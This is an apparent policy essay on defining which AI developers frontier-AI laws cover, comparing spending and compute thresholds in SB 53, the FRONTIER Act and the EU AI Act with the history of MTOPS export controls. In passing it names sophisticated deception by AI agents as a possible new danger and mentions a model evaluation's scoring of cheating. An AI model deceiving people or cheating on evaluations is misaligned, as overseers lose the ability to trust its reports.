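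Defining the class by dangerous abilities has a different drawback, which is that developers would have a reason not to look for such abilities.

Companies change more slowly than models, and six companies had models on both the 2025 and the 2026 list of leading models. Ball and Ramakrishnan also expect legislators without technical training to find a company's spending easier to follow than its training methods.

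Some dangers come from how a developer operates rather than from the properties of any one model. A developer might let a foreign government steal a powerful training method, fail to vet an employee who sabotages its safety systems, or quietly abolish an internal safety body. It might also run hundreds of small models together, each below the regulatory threshold. Duties on the company can cover these dangers, along with models it never releases and tests like the one that led to the attack on Hugging Face.

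Ball and Ramakrishnan also think such duties are easier to write, because the law doesn't have to define a "new" model. A company could report at regular intervals on any dangerous abilities it had found. Between those reports, it could disclose any major decision likely to make its systems much more capable. But someone would still have to judge which decisions are major, and Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that measuring abilities and risks would remain hard.

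### The comparison with banks

American law regulates medicines mainly product by product. Developing a drug takes years, and once the company has shipped it, little the company does can make it more dangerous. Banks and insurers offer products that change quickly, and a failure in a bank's procedures can suddenly make a safe product risky. Regulators therefore supervise the institutions themselves, often with stricter rules for larger ones.

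Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers resemble banks. Hundreds of millions of people may rely on an AI system while its developer keeps updating it and attackers keep finding new ways to subvert it, so its safety depends on continuous monitoring.

The comparison with banking works best for models that run on the developer's own servers. A published open-weight model is more like a drug that has left the factory, because its developer can no longer monitor or repair every copy. A bank's assets also roughly indicate how much damage its failure could do, but a small AI company can cause as much harm as a large one if its model is equally good at hacking.

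### The proposed trigger

Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Only research aimed at broadly capable models counts, so a bank that builds fraud detectors would not be covered. They offer the figure only as an illustration, and say a law could count spending on compute alone or combine several tests.

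Ball's own draft statute, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, would require any developer that spent $1 billion over 36 months to publish a safety framework. That yearly spending is about a third of the rate in the joint paper. The draft has no compute threshold.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also describe a hybrid in which the law covers a whole company once it trains one model above a compute threshold. They call this a "sensible, intermediate step", and legislators have mostly chosen hybrids.

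### Revenue and spending tiers

The $500 million revenue test in California's SB 53 applies only to developers that have trained, or started training, a frontier model. It counts revenue from the previous calendar year, including that of affiliated companies. Smaller frontier developers still have to report on each new model, but only large ones need a safety framework, which must cover internal use of models, company governance and the security of unreleased weights.

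The law also fines only large developers, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). A smaller developer that fails to publish its report does not face this main penalty.

California's legislators knew that the revenue test might leave out dangerous models. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) includes their finding that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that more legislation may then be needed.

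The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would add two tiers above the basic one. To enter a higher tier, a company would have to meet tests for both revenue and AI spending. Both figures would cover the previous 36 months, include affiliates, and be recalculated every month.

| Tier, for developers with a model above 10^26 FLOP | Revenue over 36 months | AI spending over 36 months | Main duties added |
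| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework; pay for a yearly independent audit; register with the government |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Hire a licensed organisation to assess whether the safeguards are adequate |

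The yearly audit checks whether a large developer follows its own framework. For a very large developer, the licensed organisation also judges whether the framework is good enough. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Trahan explains that the Commerce Secretary could restrict a frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, even if the developer used it only internally. This power would apply to all three tiers.

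Scott Franklin, one of the sponsors, said that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). *Congress moves at tech pace*, a July 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that the top tier would contain about five companies.

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan was rewriting the bill and might proceed without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte. The new version would reportedly add disclosure and audit duties for companies whose AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Those duties would concern how a company develops models, which Ball and Ramakrishnan wanted regulation to cover.

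### Three invented developers

Suppose three companies have models that do equally well on general benchmarks and hacking tests. Alder sells a popular chatbot. Birch is a research company with rich investors and almost no customers. Cedar is a start-up that found a much cheaper way to train its model. Each company's revenue and spending are spread evenly over the three years.

| | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
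| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training compute of best model | 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 3 × 10^26 FLOP | 2 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Revenue over 36 months | $30 billion | $10 million | $20 million |
| AI spending over 36 months | $45 billion | $12 billion | $90 million |
| FRONTIER Act | Very large | Frontier developer only | Not covered |
| SB 53 | Large | Frontier developer only | Not covered |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample trigger | Covered | Covered | Not covered |

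Birch spends enough for the top tier, but its revenue is too low even for the middle one. An earlier draft of the bill relied on revenue alone, and *Congress moves at tech pace* called the result the "Ilya loophole", after Ilya Sutskever, whose company Safe Superintelligence had plenty of capital and no revenue. The new bill only partly closes this loophole, although the post credits the bill with closing it. Birch would have to publish reports on its models but would not need a safety framework or an audit.

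Daniel King, a researcher at a think tank called the Foundation for American Innovation, criticises this part of the bill. He wants a company to count as very large if it passes either the revenue or the spending threshold. That change would put Birch in the top tier with Alder.

It would not affect Cedar, because the money tests apply only to companies that have already passed 10^26 FLOP. Lowering the compute threshold to 10^25 would bring Cedar into the basic tier, along with many developers of less capable models. King also suggests that a model could qualify by scoring high on any one of several benchmarks that the Commerce Department chooses. Cedar would then have to publish a report and disclose incidents, but it would still be too small to need an audit.

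The bill's emergency power also applies only to frontier models, so if Cedar's model proved dangerous, the government would have to use another power, such as the export controls it used against Anthropic. In the EU, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes, the Commission could designate Cedar's model directly.

### Hassabis's "Frontier Labs"

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026) to classify companies by what their models can do. He called for an American standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices Wall Street under government oversight. AI companies would mostly fund the new body, and its board would include independent experts and open-source representatives.

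The body would choose a set of benchmarks and update them regularly. Any organisation whose model scored above the thresholds would become a "Frontier Lab", whatever its revenue, spending or training compute. If the thresholds were low enough to include Alder's model, Birch and Cedar would qualify too. Start-ups and universities would be exempt only while their models scored below the thresholds.

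At first, Frontier Labs would voluntarily submit models up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States. Hassabis would also encourage the labs to vet key staff, protect their systems and fund safety research. The body could coordinate a slowdown among the labs.

This covers Cedar, but it depends on the kind of capability measurement that Ball and Ramakrishnan wanted to avoid in a trigger. In Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), Hassabis predicts that companies will value the "prestige" of the label. That prestige might attract a start-up while testing is voluntary, but once a failed test could block a release, the start-up would have a reason to score just below the threshold.

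### Splitting companies and counting costs

A developer could try to avoid a spending threshold by dividing its research among several companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that other areas of law already deal with this tactic. Banking regulators look at who controls a group of companies, and courts can disregard corporate boundaries that owners have abused. Few companies work at the frontier, so an attempt to hide one would be obvious. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act also add affiliates' money to the developer's own.

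Spending can be as hard to count as compute. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns that some accounting practices would let developers leave out substantial parts of their development work. The FRONTIER Act prevents one such practice by counting spending whether a company books it as an immediate expense or spreads it over several years.

Shared costs are harder to allocate. Suppose a company spends $2 billion on a data centre that both trains models and answers customers. If it attributes 40% of the cost to development, its development spending is $800 million, which is below the large tier's threshold, but if it attributes 60%, the total is $1.2 billion, which is above it.

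In its earlier comments on the draft California report, the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) preferred compute as a verifiable, though imperfect, proxy for risk. Revenue is easy to verify in audited accounts, but Birch's revenue doesn't indicate how dangerous its model is.

### Newcomers and small developers

A threshold based on past spending can also be slow to cover a new company. A company that spends $300 million a month passes the FRONTIER Act's $1 billion threshold in its fourth month but doesn't reach $10 billion until its 34th. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample trigger counts planned spending, so it would cover the company from the start.

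Ball and Ramakrishnan take the problem of small developers more seriously. If dangerous abilities spread widely, rules for the largest companies will miss many dangerous models. They argue that such rules would still be necessary, since new kinds of danger, such as sophisticated deception by AI agents, may appear first at the leading companies. If only a few smaller firms had dangerous models, legislators could write a second set of entity-based rules for them.

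If powerful models were widely held, the remaining options would be worse. Governments could restrict who may possess or use them, but Ball and Ramakrishnan think this would seriously threaten personal liberty and might not work without close international cooperation. They favour heavy investment in protecting infrastructure, but admit they have no very good answer for systems behind the frontier. The lack of an answer is an immediate problem, because Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models trail the leaders by only about four months.

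### Modified and foreign models

Someone who downloads an open-weight model and removes its safeguards may spend a few thousand dollars, far below any of the spending thresholds. Ball's draft statute treats that person as the developer of the modified model, but it still requires a published safety framework only from developers at or above the $1 billion threshold. A rule based on company size therefore has to apply to the original developer before it publishes the weights. The FRONTIER Act lists releasing weights as an example of a change that can require a new public report.

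The original developer may be abroad. The FRONTIER Act applies to companies in "interstate or foreign commerce", which should include a foreign company that sells a service to Americans. A foreign company that gives its model away may have no American revenue and no assets the government could seize to collect a fine. American officials may also be unable to inspect its accounts.

Hassabis wants his tests to apply to models from every country, whether open or closed. Access to the American market would be a strong incentive to comply for a company that sells a service there, but not for one that releases its model online for free. He told Axios that within 18 months, dangerous abilities could exist in open-source models beyond any government's control.

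### How money thresholds age

Inflation erodes a money threshold slowly. At 3% a year, $1 billion would be worth about $744 million in today's money after ten years. Growth in AI spending matters more. If a company's AI spending over the past 36 months is $250 million, and that total doubles every year, it will reach $1 billion in two years. If many companies grow like this, a tier meant for a handful of developers will cover many more.

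Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that legislators would have to revise the threshold, but expect them to do so much less often than with a model-based one. Raising the threshold would keep the tier small, but companies like Cedar would fall even further below the level at which the law applies, while better training methods would let them build more capable models for the same $90 million.

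## What earlier moving thresholds showed

The United States restricted exports of powerful computers, which other countries could use to design nuclear weapons, submarines and aircraft. It defined which computers were restricted by how many calculations they could do per second. As computers got faster, officials raised the limit seven times between 1992 and 2002, and in 2006 they replaced the unit of measurement.

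### Seven increases in ten years

US export controls rated computers in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Manufacturers calculated each computer's rating from its design, and exporters needed a licence from the Commerce Department if the rating exceeded the limit for the buyer's country. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a Congressional Research Service report, traces the limits from 1992, when exporters needed a licence for any computer above 195 MTOPS.

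In January 1996 the government sorted countries into four tiers. Exporters needed no licence for tier 1, mainly Western Europe and Japan, and could sell almost nothing to tier 4, which included Iran and Libya. Most of the argument was about tier 3, which included China, Russia, India and Israel. Its limits began at 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers and 2,000 for military ones.

| Announced | Limit in MTOPS | Exports it applied to | Time until the next change |
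| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1992 | 195 | General | About 2 years |
| 1994 | 1,500 | General | About 2 years |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | Civilian buyers in tier 3 | 3½ years |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | Civilian buyers in tier 3 | 6 months |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | Civilian buyers in tier 3 | 6 months |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | All buyers in tier 3 | 5 months |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | All buyers in tier 3 | 1 year |
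| January 2002 | 190,000 | All buyers in tier 3 | Over 4 years, until the new unit |

Overall, the limit rose almost a thousandfold in ten years, which means it doubled about once a year.

### Why ordinary computers kept crossing the limit

The 1996 limits were still in force when mass-produced chips passed them. GAO, Congress's audit agency, listed two such chips in *Export Controls* (1999). Motorola's G4 and AMD's Athlon, both on sale that October, each exceeded the 2,000 MTOPS limit for military buyers. A computer with eight of Intel's Pentium III Xeon processors was rated at 8,983 MTOPS, above the civilian limit of 7,000. By 2004, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson, most new desktop computers were rated between 6,000 and 12,000.

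An outdated limit also made officials review many routine sales. A defence law of November 1997 required exporters to notify the Commerce Department before selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country. Over the next 21 months, the government approved 4,092 computers for those countries, and only 141 of them required a licence.

Officials based new limits on the computers they expected manufacturers to be selling in large numbers soon. The limit announced in 1999 was 12,300 MTOPS, just above the 12,251 rating of an eight-processor Xeon computer that the industry expected by July 2000. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) describes the same method a year later, when officials expected a 26,000 MTOPS computer to be widely available within months and set the limit at 28,000. The 190,000 limit of 2002 matched a server with 32 of Intel's Itanium processors. In effect, the threshold was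 relative to widely sold computers instead of the most advanced ones.

A formula based on chip speed alone would have fallen behind the computers that officials used as a reference. From the Xeon in the 1999 forecast to the Itanium, the rating of a single processor rose from 1,750 to 6,500 MTOPS, a factor of about 3.7. The limit rose by a factor of about 15 because the reference computers had also gone from 8 processors to 32.

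GAO complained that basing the limit on availability ignored the purpose of the controls. The 1997 law required the president to report every significant military use of the newly released computers and how those uses would affect American security. The report for the August 2000 increase covered only 22 of 172 known military uses and did not assess their effects. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) called for a more thorough analysis of the second increase after that. The government had defended this method in its 1999 report, arguing that computers at every level had significant military uses, so availability was the only practical basis for a limit.

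Availability was also less certain than officials claimed. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) found that the Stanford University study behind the 1996 limits had no empirical evidence that the computers were "uncontrollable". Foreign companies did not readily supply tier 3 countries with unrestricted computers above 2,000 MTOPS. But GAO accepted in 1999 that American processors and other parts were widely sold, so buyers could assemble such computers themselves. Officials were therefore raising the limit partly because of parts they already allowed companies to export.

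Legal delays made the revisions less useful. The threshold above which exporters had to give notice could change only 180 days after the president reported to Congress, so the August 2000 threshold of 28,000 MTOPS took effect on 26 February 2001. Congress had meanwhile shortened the wait to 60 days, and *High Performance Computer Export* gives 20 March 2001 as the date for the next threshold, 85,000 MTOPS, which means the earlier one lasted about three weeks.

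In 2006 the Commerce Department's export-control bureau also found a figure of 500 MTOPS, dating from 1993, that it had "repeatedly overlooked" while raising the main limit. Sales to countries under anti-terrorism controls still needed a licence above 6 MTOPS, roughly the speed of an Intel 386 chip. That old limit was meant to cover almost every computer, so faster chips did not make it obsolete.

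### When a new number no longer helps

With MTOPS, both the threshold and the metric became outdated. Officials can fix an outdated threshold by moving it, provided the metric still ranks products correctly. Moving the threshold doesn't help when the metric ranks less important products above more important ones, because any threshold that covers the important products also covers the others.

The moving limit on computer exports worked best for single machines, but by 2000 buyers could link many small computers into a cluster. GAO reported that people had built clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second) from parts that needed no licence, when the limit for a single computer was 28,000. Linking the computers added only 10% to 30% to their cost. Raising the limit to 70,000 would have put single computers and clusters on the same footing for a while, but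 buyers could then have linked the larger computers that no longer needed a licence.

Clusters of computers could only partly replace powerful single computers. They were harder to run than to build, and they performed at most about a third as well as the best purpose-built parallel computers. Some problems also could not be split among many machines. A limit on single computers could therefore still obstruct a few military uses, though GAO concluded that the controls as a whole were ineffective.

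The rating also left out how fast a computer retrieved data from memory and moved it between processors. Because it counted low-precision operations, which are common in multimedia software, it could exaggerate a computer's scientific ability by up to a factor of two. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) gives another reason for dropping the rating. MTOPS treated clusters of cheap processors as equivalent to vector supercomputers, which are built to order, apply one instruction to many numbers at once, and matter more for national security.

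The new unit, the weighted teraflop, counts only high-precision operations and gives vector processors three times as much weight:

weighted teraflops = w × R

Here R is the peak speed in trillions of operations per second, and w is 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for others. The new limit was 0.75.

Suppose a vector supercomputer has a peak speed of 1 trillion operations per second and a cluster of ordinary processors has a peak speed of 2 trillion. Any limit on peak speed that covers the supercomputer also covers the cluster. The new unit gives ordinary processors a lower weight, so the supercomputer scores 0.9 and the cluster 0.6, and a limit between those scores covers only the supercomputer. The bureau called the lower weight a "rough approximation" of how the two types compared across a range of uses.

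Officials took about ten years to make this change. The Stanford study had already concluded in 1995 that MTOPS was a poor basis for export controls. In 1997, a group of experts from government, industry and academia decided that MTOPS still worked for single processors, but advised re-evaluating any such measure every two years. The government raised the threshold six times after the Stanford study before it adopted a new unit.

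One reason for the delay was that the alternatives also had faults. Counting processors would have spared officials from changing the rule whenever chips got faster, but experts could not agree on what counted as a processor. If the rule had used a standard benchmark, manufacturers could have designed computers to get around it. Some people preferred to keep MTOPS because every company already knew how to use it, and they thought an imperfect measure was better than none.

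The 1997 law was another obstacle. In January 2001 President Clinton said he favoured ending the computer controls because they lacked a meaningful standard, but the law required him to keep them. The House of Representatives rejected a repeal by 217 votes to 207 in May 2003. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 40 countries that coordinate their export controls, finally adopted the new unit in December 2005.

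Even then, officials solved the clustering problem partly by ending controls on widely available lower-end systems. They set the new limit with Chinese clusters in mind, but it also became outdated. Visual Compliance's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers* reproduces a later rule showing that the Wassenaar countries agreed to raise the limit in December 2009. The president's report to Congress did not come until February 2011, 14 months later.

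For AI, Bommasani and colleagues recommend that policymakers have ways both to update a threshold's value and to replace its metric.

### Merger thresholds that rise by formula

American merger law updates a number without a new decision each time. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, companies planning a large acquisition must notify the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department and then wait, usually for 30 days, before completing it. The basic threshold was $15 million until Congress raised it to $50 million in 2000. Since 2005 the Commission has adjusted it every year in line with gross national product (GNP):

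threshold = $50 million × latest GNP / GNP in 2003

The US threshold for reporting mergers, which is tied to gross national product (GNP), had reached $126.4 million by 2025. Officials and companies don't have to renegotiate the figure each year, because they accept GNP as a measure of the economy.

AI has no official statistic comparable to GNP, which is used to adjust merger thresholds. If a formula lowered a compute threshold to match gains in algorithmic efficiency, assuming threefold instead of tenfold yearly gains would make the threshold wrong by a factor of 37 after three years. Using 5% instead of 4% for annual GNP growth would change a merger threshold by about 3% over the same period.

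Adjusting a threshold by formula also can't fix a poor metric. The price of an acquisition is only a rough guide to its effect on competition, since a dominant company may pay little for a start-up that would have become a serious rival. The agencies can still investigate deals below the threshold, but the FRONTIER Act's emergency power would not apply to models below its compute threshold.

### Medical devices that change as planned

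The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve future versions of a medical device before they exist. A manufacturer normally needs a new review if it significantly changes a device. A December 2022 law lets it instead submit a "predetermined change control plan", which sets out the changes it intends to make, how it will test them and what risks they carry. Once the FDA has approved the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. Other significant changes still need a review.

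The FDA had already tried the idea in February 2020 with Caption Guidance, AI software that helps medical staff take ultrasound images of the heart. Its developer's plan covered later improvements.

This works because the device has a defined purpose, and the manufacturer can show that each new version still serves it safely. A similar plan could cover limited changes to an AI model, such as the new classifier Anthropic trained for Claude Fable 5. A regulator could have agreed in advance which attacks a new classifier must block and what share of harmless requests it may reject.

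Approving a whole new generation this way would be much harder, because a general-purpose model has no single purpose to test it against. A plan could require more tests for any unexpected ability, but the regulator could not promise in advance to approve the result.

### What carries over to AI models

Either the number in a compute threshold or the metric itself can become outdated. If better training methods reach every developer at once, compute still ranks that year's models fairly well, and a regulator can lower the number to keep covering a dangerous ability. Compute ranks models poorly when only some have been trained to reason, or when a developer distils a small model from a large one. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* warns that a rule built on layers of proxies for risk can easily drift from its purpose.

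Clustering has AI counterparts, such as running many small models together or giving one model more time to answer. In 2000 GAO described a proposal to rate a computer by how far its buyer could upgrade it, so a machine sold with one processor and three empty slots would count as a four-processor machine. A regulator could similarly test an AI model after cheap fine-tuning and with extra computation for its answers. Critics of the computer proposal replied that buyers could later install faster chips than the rating had anticipated. New ways of using an AI model can likewise make it more capable than the regulator's test showed.

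AI models leave officials less time to react. If the length of the tasks that models can complete doubles every four months, as recent estimates suggest, it almost triples during a 180-day wait. Chip makers could also tell export officials the ratings of processors due in the following six months, whereas AI developers can't forecast a model's abilities as reliably.

Measuring those abilities is harder than rating a computer. The 1997 expert group found that a computer's real performance could differ from its MTOPS rating by up to a factor of two. METR's two results for GPT-5.6 Sol differed by a factor of 24, depending on how METR scored cheating. Training compute is more like MTOPS because developers can calculate it by an agreed method, but officials still dropped MTOPS once it no longer measured what they cared about.

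Copying makes mistakes harder to correct. In the 1990s American officials traced computers that had reached a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory without a licence, and after two years of negotiations Russia agreed to move them to a commercial centre. China returned another computer that had gone to a military research institute. Nobody can recall an open-weight model this way, because users can make any number of copies at almost no cost. In this respect open-weight models are more like the software that ran on those computers. Most of the officials GAO interviewed in 2000 thought commercial software with both civilian and military uses was impossible to control, and some of the software that computer clusters needed was already free online.

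The harm from updating a threshold late depends on whether the threshold is too low or too high. While the MTOPS limit was too low, companies applied for unnecessary licences or lost sales until officials raised it. A compute threshold can become too high as methods improve, and a developer may then publish a dangerous model that the rule does not cover. Lowering the threshold afterwards won't remove the copies.

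## How the line is revised, and by whom

How long an outdated threshold stays in force depends on who has the legal power to change it. Legislators who keep that power have to pass a new law for each change. If they give it to officials, changes can come faster, but the officials may favour particular companies, regulate more than legislators intended, or fail to act.

The EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act bill divide the power to revise the line in different ways. The table uses the bill's July 2026 text.

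| | EU AI Act, Article 51(3) | California SB 53 | FRONTIER Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who reviews the definition | European Commission | California Department of Technology | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
| What the reviewer can change | The compute threshold; it can also add benchmarks and indicators | Nothing; it makes recommendations to the legislature | The compute, revenue and spending thresholds |
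| Direction | Up or down | Up or down, by new statute | Up only |
| Timetable | "When necessary" | Every year, starting by 1 January 2027 | At least every two years |
| Outside check | The European Parliament or the Council can block a change | Legislators have to pass it | Public comment and the courts |
| Wait before a change takes effect | Usually three months, or up to six | Depends on the new statute | At least 180 days after final publication |

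Suppose that in January 2027 developers learn to train with 10^25 FLOP a model as capable as one that used to take 10^26. The European Commission could adopt a lower threshold that year. California's department could recommend one by January 2028. If legislators then moved as fast as they did with SB 53, which took effect a year after its introduction, the new threshold would apply from January 2029. If the length of the tasks that models can complete kept doubling every four months, as it has recently, it would have doubled six times by then. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials could not lower the threshold themselves.

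### The EU's power to amend and designate

Article 51(3) lets the Commission change the threshold by a delegated act, which amends part of a law without the full legislative procedure. The Commission drafts the change and sends it to the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments. Either can reject the change within three months, and either can extend that period by another three. They can also take the power away from the Commission.

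*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* notes that the Commission can also add to the benchmarks and indicators, as well as amend the compute figure, for instance when algorithms or hardware become more efficient. If compute became a poor guide to ability, the Commission could rely more on other measures. American officials, by contrast, took about ten years to replace MTOPS.

The Act sets no deadline for the Commission to review the threshold. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that by 9 April 2026 the Commission had not committed to an update, even though experts and EU governments had urged one. The threshold dated from 2023, and he expected tens of models to pass it in the following months.

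The Commission could raise the compute threshold to keep the class small, or lower it to keep covering a dangerous ability as that ability takes less compute to achieve. One figure can't do both, and the right choice isn't obvious. A fixed review date would make the Commission explain its decision, even if it decided to change nothing, but wouldn't settle which way the threshold should move.

The Commission can also bring a single model under the rules without changing the threshold, either on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert", a formal warning from a panel of independent scientists. It must decide whether the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The Act lists seven criteria for this decision, including the model's size, training data, benchmark results and number of users.

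Designation suits an isolated case, such as one start-up that finds a very cheap way to train a strong model. It works less well once an ability has spread. If 40 developers can train models with a dangerous ability below the threshold, the Commission has to make 40 decisions, whereas one lower threshold would cover all the models. The Commission also has to find each model itself, because a provider that stays below the threshold has no duty to notify it.

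A provider can contest the presumption that applies to models above the threshold. It can also ask the Commission to reassess an individual designation after six months, but it must give new and objective reasons. A model can fall somewhat behind newer ones in six months, so the provider may well have new evidence by then. Providers can also challenge the Commission's decisions in the EU's courts.

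The Act also requires the Commission to publish a list of the models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, so outsiders can check at least the results of officials' discretion.

### California's annual advice

SB 53 requires the Department of Technology, which oversees the state government's computer systems, to review the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" each year and advise legislators on whether and how to update them. The department's first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027.

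The law requires the department to consult academics, companies, open-source developers and government bodies. It must also consider whether developers could tell before training that a definition covers them, and whether outsiders could verify this. These criteria favour training compute over capability, but the department can recommend a different kind of definition, such as the performance clause that legislators removed from SB 1047.

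Unlike SB 1047, SB 53 lets only the legislature reset the compute threshold. This makes it hard for an official to expand the law arbitrarily, but legislators have to find time for any change among the other bills they want to pass. The department's report could at least make it more visible when they don't act.

The department must also try to align its recommendations with federal definitions where that fits the purposes of SB 53. If Congress passes the FRONTIER Act, how federal officials revise their threshold could therefore influence California's threshold.

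### The FRONTIER Act's one-way threshold

The text from the U.S. House of Representatives requires the Under Secretary to set each threshold at the level "best calculated" to cover models and developers that present catastrophic risk and to leave out those that do not. The Under Secretary must take into account advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency, the cost of training, inflation and the effect on companies.

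However, the bill lets the Under Secretary only raise the thresholds. If the official concluded that models trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP now present catastrophic risk, meeting the goal would require a threshold below that figure, but the official could not set one below 10^26. Algorithmic efficiency can therefore be a reason to leave the threshold where it is, but it cannot lead to a lower one.

The drafters may have had good reasons for this. A small developer can be sure that no official will bring it under the law by changing a number, and Congress keeps the power to decide whether to regulate more companies. As hardware gets cheaper, more developers will also cross a fixed compute threshold, including some whose models raise no concern.

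The bill's definition of catastrophic risk offers another argument against lowering the threshold when models below it gain a dangerous ability. The definition counts a model's help with a weapon only if that help is "not publicly available". If anyone can already download a model that gives the same help, a new model arguably adds no catastrophic risk.

That defence has limits. The same definition excludes information only if it is publicly accessible from a source "other than a foundation model", which suggests that the drafters did not want one dangerous model to be grounds for exempting the next. An autonomous cyberattack that causes enough harm counts whether or not other models could have carried it out. The first cheap model with a dangerous ability may also appear before any open-weight model has it.

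Slow revisions would do limited harm because the threshold can only rise, so a delay would mostly make developers of less worrying models publish unnecessary reports. The Under Secretary has to review the thresholds only once every two years, in which time task lengths would grow 64-fold at the recent pace. If an increase became justified just after one review, and the official waited for the next and then took nine months to write the rule, the new threshold would take effect 39 months later, though the official could start sooner. Annual reviews would do little to help unless officials could also lower the threshold.

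Other parts of the bill require more frequent updates. Every year, officials must review the minimum requirements for safety frameworks. The organisations that assess the largest developers must explain how their tests will keep pace with new technology, and can lose their licences if their methods become obsolete. These provisions could keep the duties up to date, but only for companies that the thresholds still cover.

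A mistaken increase would also be hard to undo. Suppose one Under Secretary raises the threshold to 10^28 FLOP and the next thinks that is far too high. The new official could try to restore the figure in the statute, but a developer would probably argue in court that this is a decrease, which the bill does not authorise. The higher threshold could remain in place until a court or Congress settled the matter.

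Each increase would also narrow the government's emergency power, which applies only to frontier models. If the threshold rose from 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP, the Commerce Secretary could no longer use that power against a model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, even if it later turned out to be dangerous.

The July bill would stop states from filling much of this gap. According to the summary from Rep. Trahan's office, states could not impose new substantive duties on AI developers for outside audits, incident reporting or transparency about catastrophic risk. A state that tried to apply such duties to models below the federal threshold would probably face a lawsuit.

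Representative Lori Trahan changed that part in a revised outline on 19 November. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the new version would keep more protective state laws and override weaker ones. States could then presumably cover models that federal officials could not. Trahan had not released the full text by 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

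Companies that object to differing state laws have reason to prefer the July version. CCIA, a technology trade group, estimates that overriding state AI laws would leave the federal government about $600 billion better off through 2035, mostly from extra tax revenue as AI is adopted faster. That estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions, and it doesn't show that a national rule needs a threshold that officials can only raise.

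### What American law lets an agency do

Congress could let the Under Secretary raise or lower the threshold, but American agencies usually have to go through notice and comment first. In this procedure, the agency publishes a proposal, takes public comments, responds to them and publishes a final rule. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, this takes from several months to several years. If a rule is economically significant, a White House office also reviews it, which typically adds several more months.

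The final rule then normally takes effect after 30 to 60 days, while the FRONTIER Act sets a minimum of 180 days. Agencies can skip some steps for "good cause". In October 2023, for example, the Commerce Department waived the usual 30-day wait for a rule restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China. Congress can also shorten the procedure or set deadlines, so a statute could let officials lower the threshold faster when they find a dangerous ability in a model below it.

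Courts also limit an agency's power to revise the line. Under *Chevron* deference, judges accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended this doctrine in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* in 2024, and judges now follow an agency's interpretation only if it persuades them.

A federal statute regulated "small electric motors", and in 2010 the Energy Department decided that these included motors of up to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that anything above 1 horsepower was too powerful to be small. The court found the statute ambiguous and deferred to the department. Today a court might instead decide for itself which definition fits the statute better.

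"Frontier model" could cause the same kind of dispute. Suppose Congress covered any model as capable as one trained with 10^26 FLOP in 2024 but didn't say who should work out how much compute that takes in later years. An agency that published a yearly figure would risk losing in court. If Congress explicitly told the agency to set the figure, *Loper Bright* would not be an obstacle.

The FRONTIER Act explicitly authorises officials to raise the compute threshold, but not to replace compute with a better measure. They would need a new statute to do that if compute were no longer a good way to rank models.

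Even a very broad authorisation may not permit every revision. Under the major questions doctrine, which the Supreme Court first named in *West Virginia v. Environmental Protection Agency* in 2022, an agency needs clear permission from Congress to decide matters of great economic or political significance. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* imagines a licensing law that tells an agency to define frontier models and update the definition regularly. The agency uses a compute threshold for ten years, until developers find a way to train very capable systems with little compute. It then adds a capability test to cover them. A court might decide that the general instruction to update the definition did not clearly permit such a large extension of the law.

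A related rule, the nondelegation doctrine, requires Congress to give agencies an "intelligible principle" to follow. Congress usually meets this requirement easily, and the Supreme Court has struck down statutes on this ground only twice, both times in 1935. Some commentators expect the Court to make the test stricter, in which case Congress might have to give agencies more guidance on the definition.

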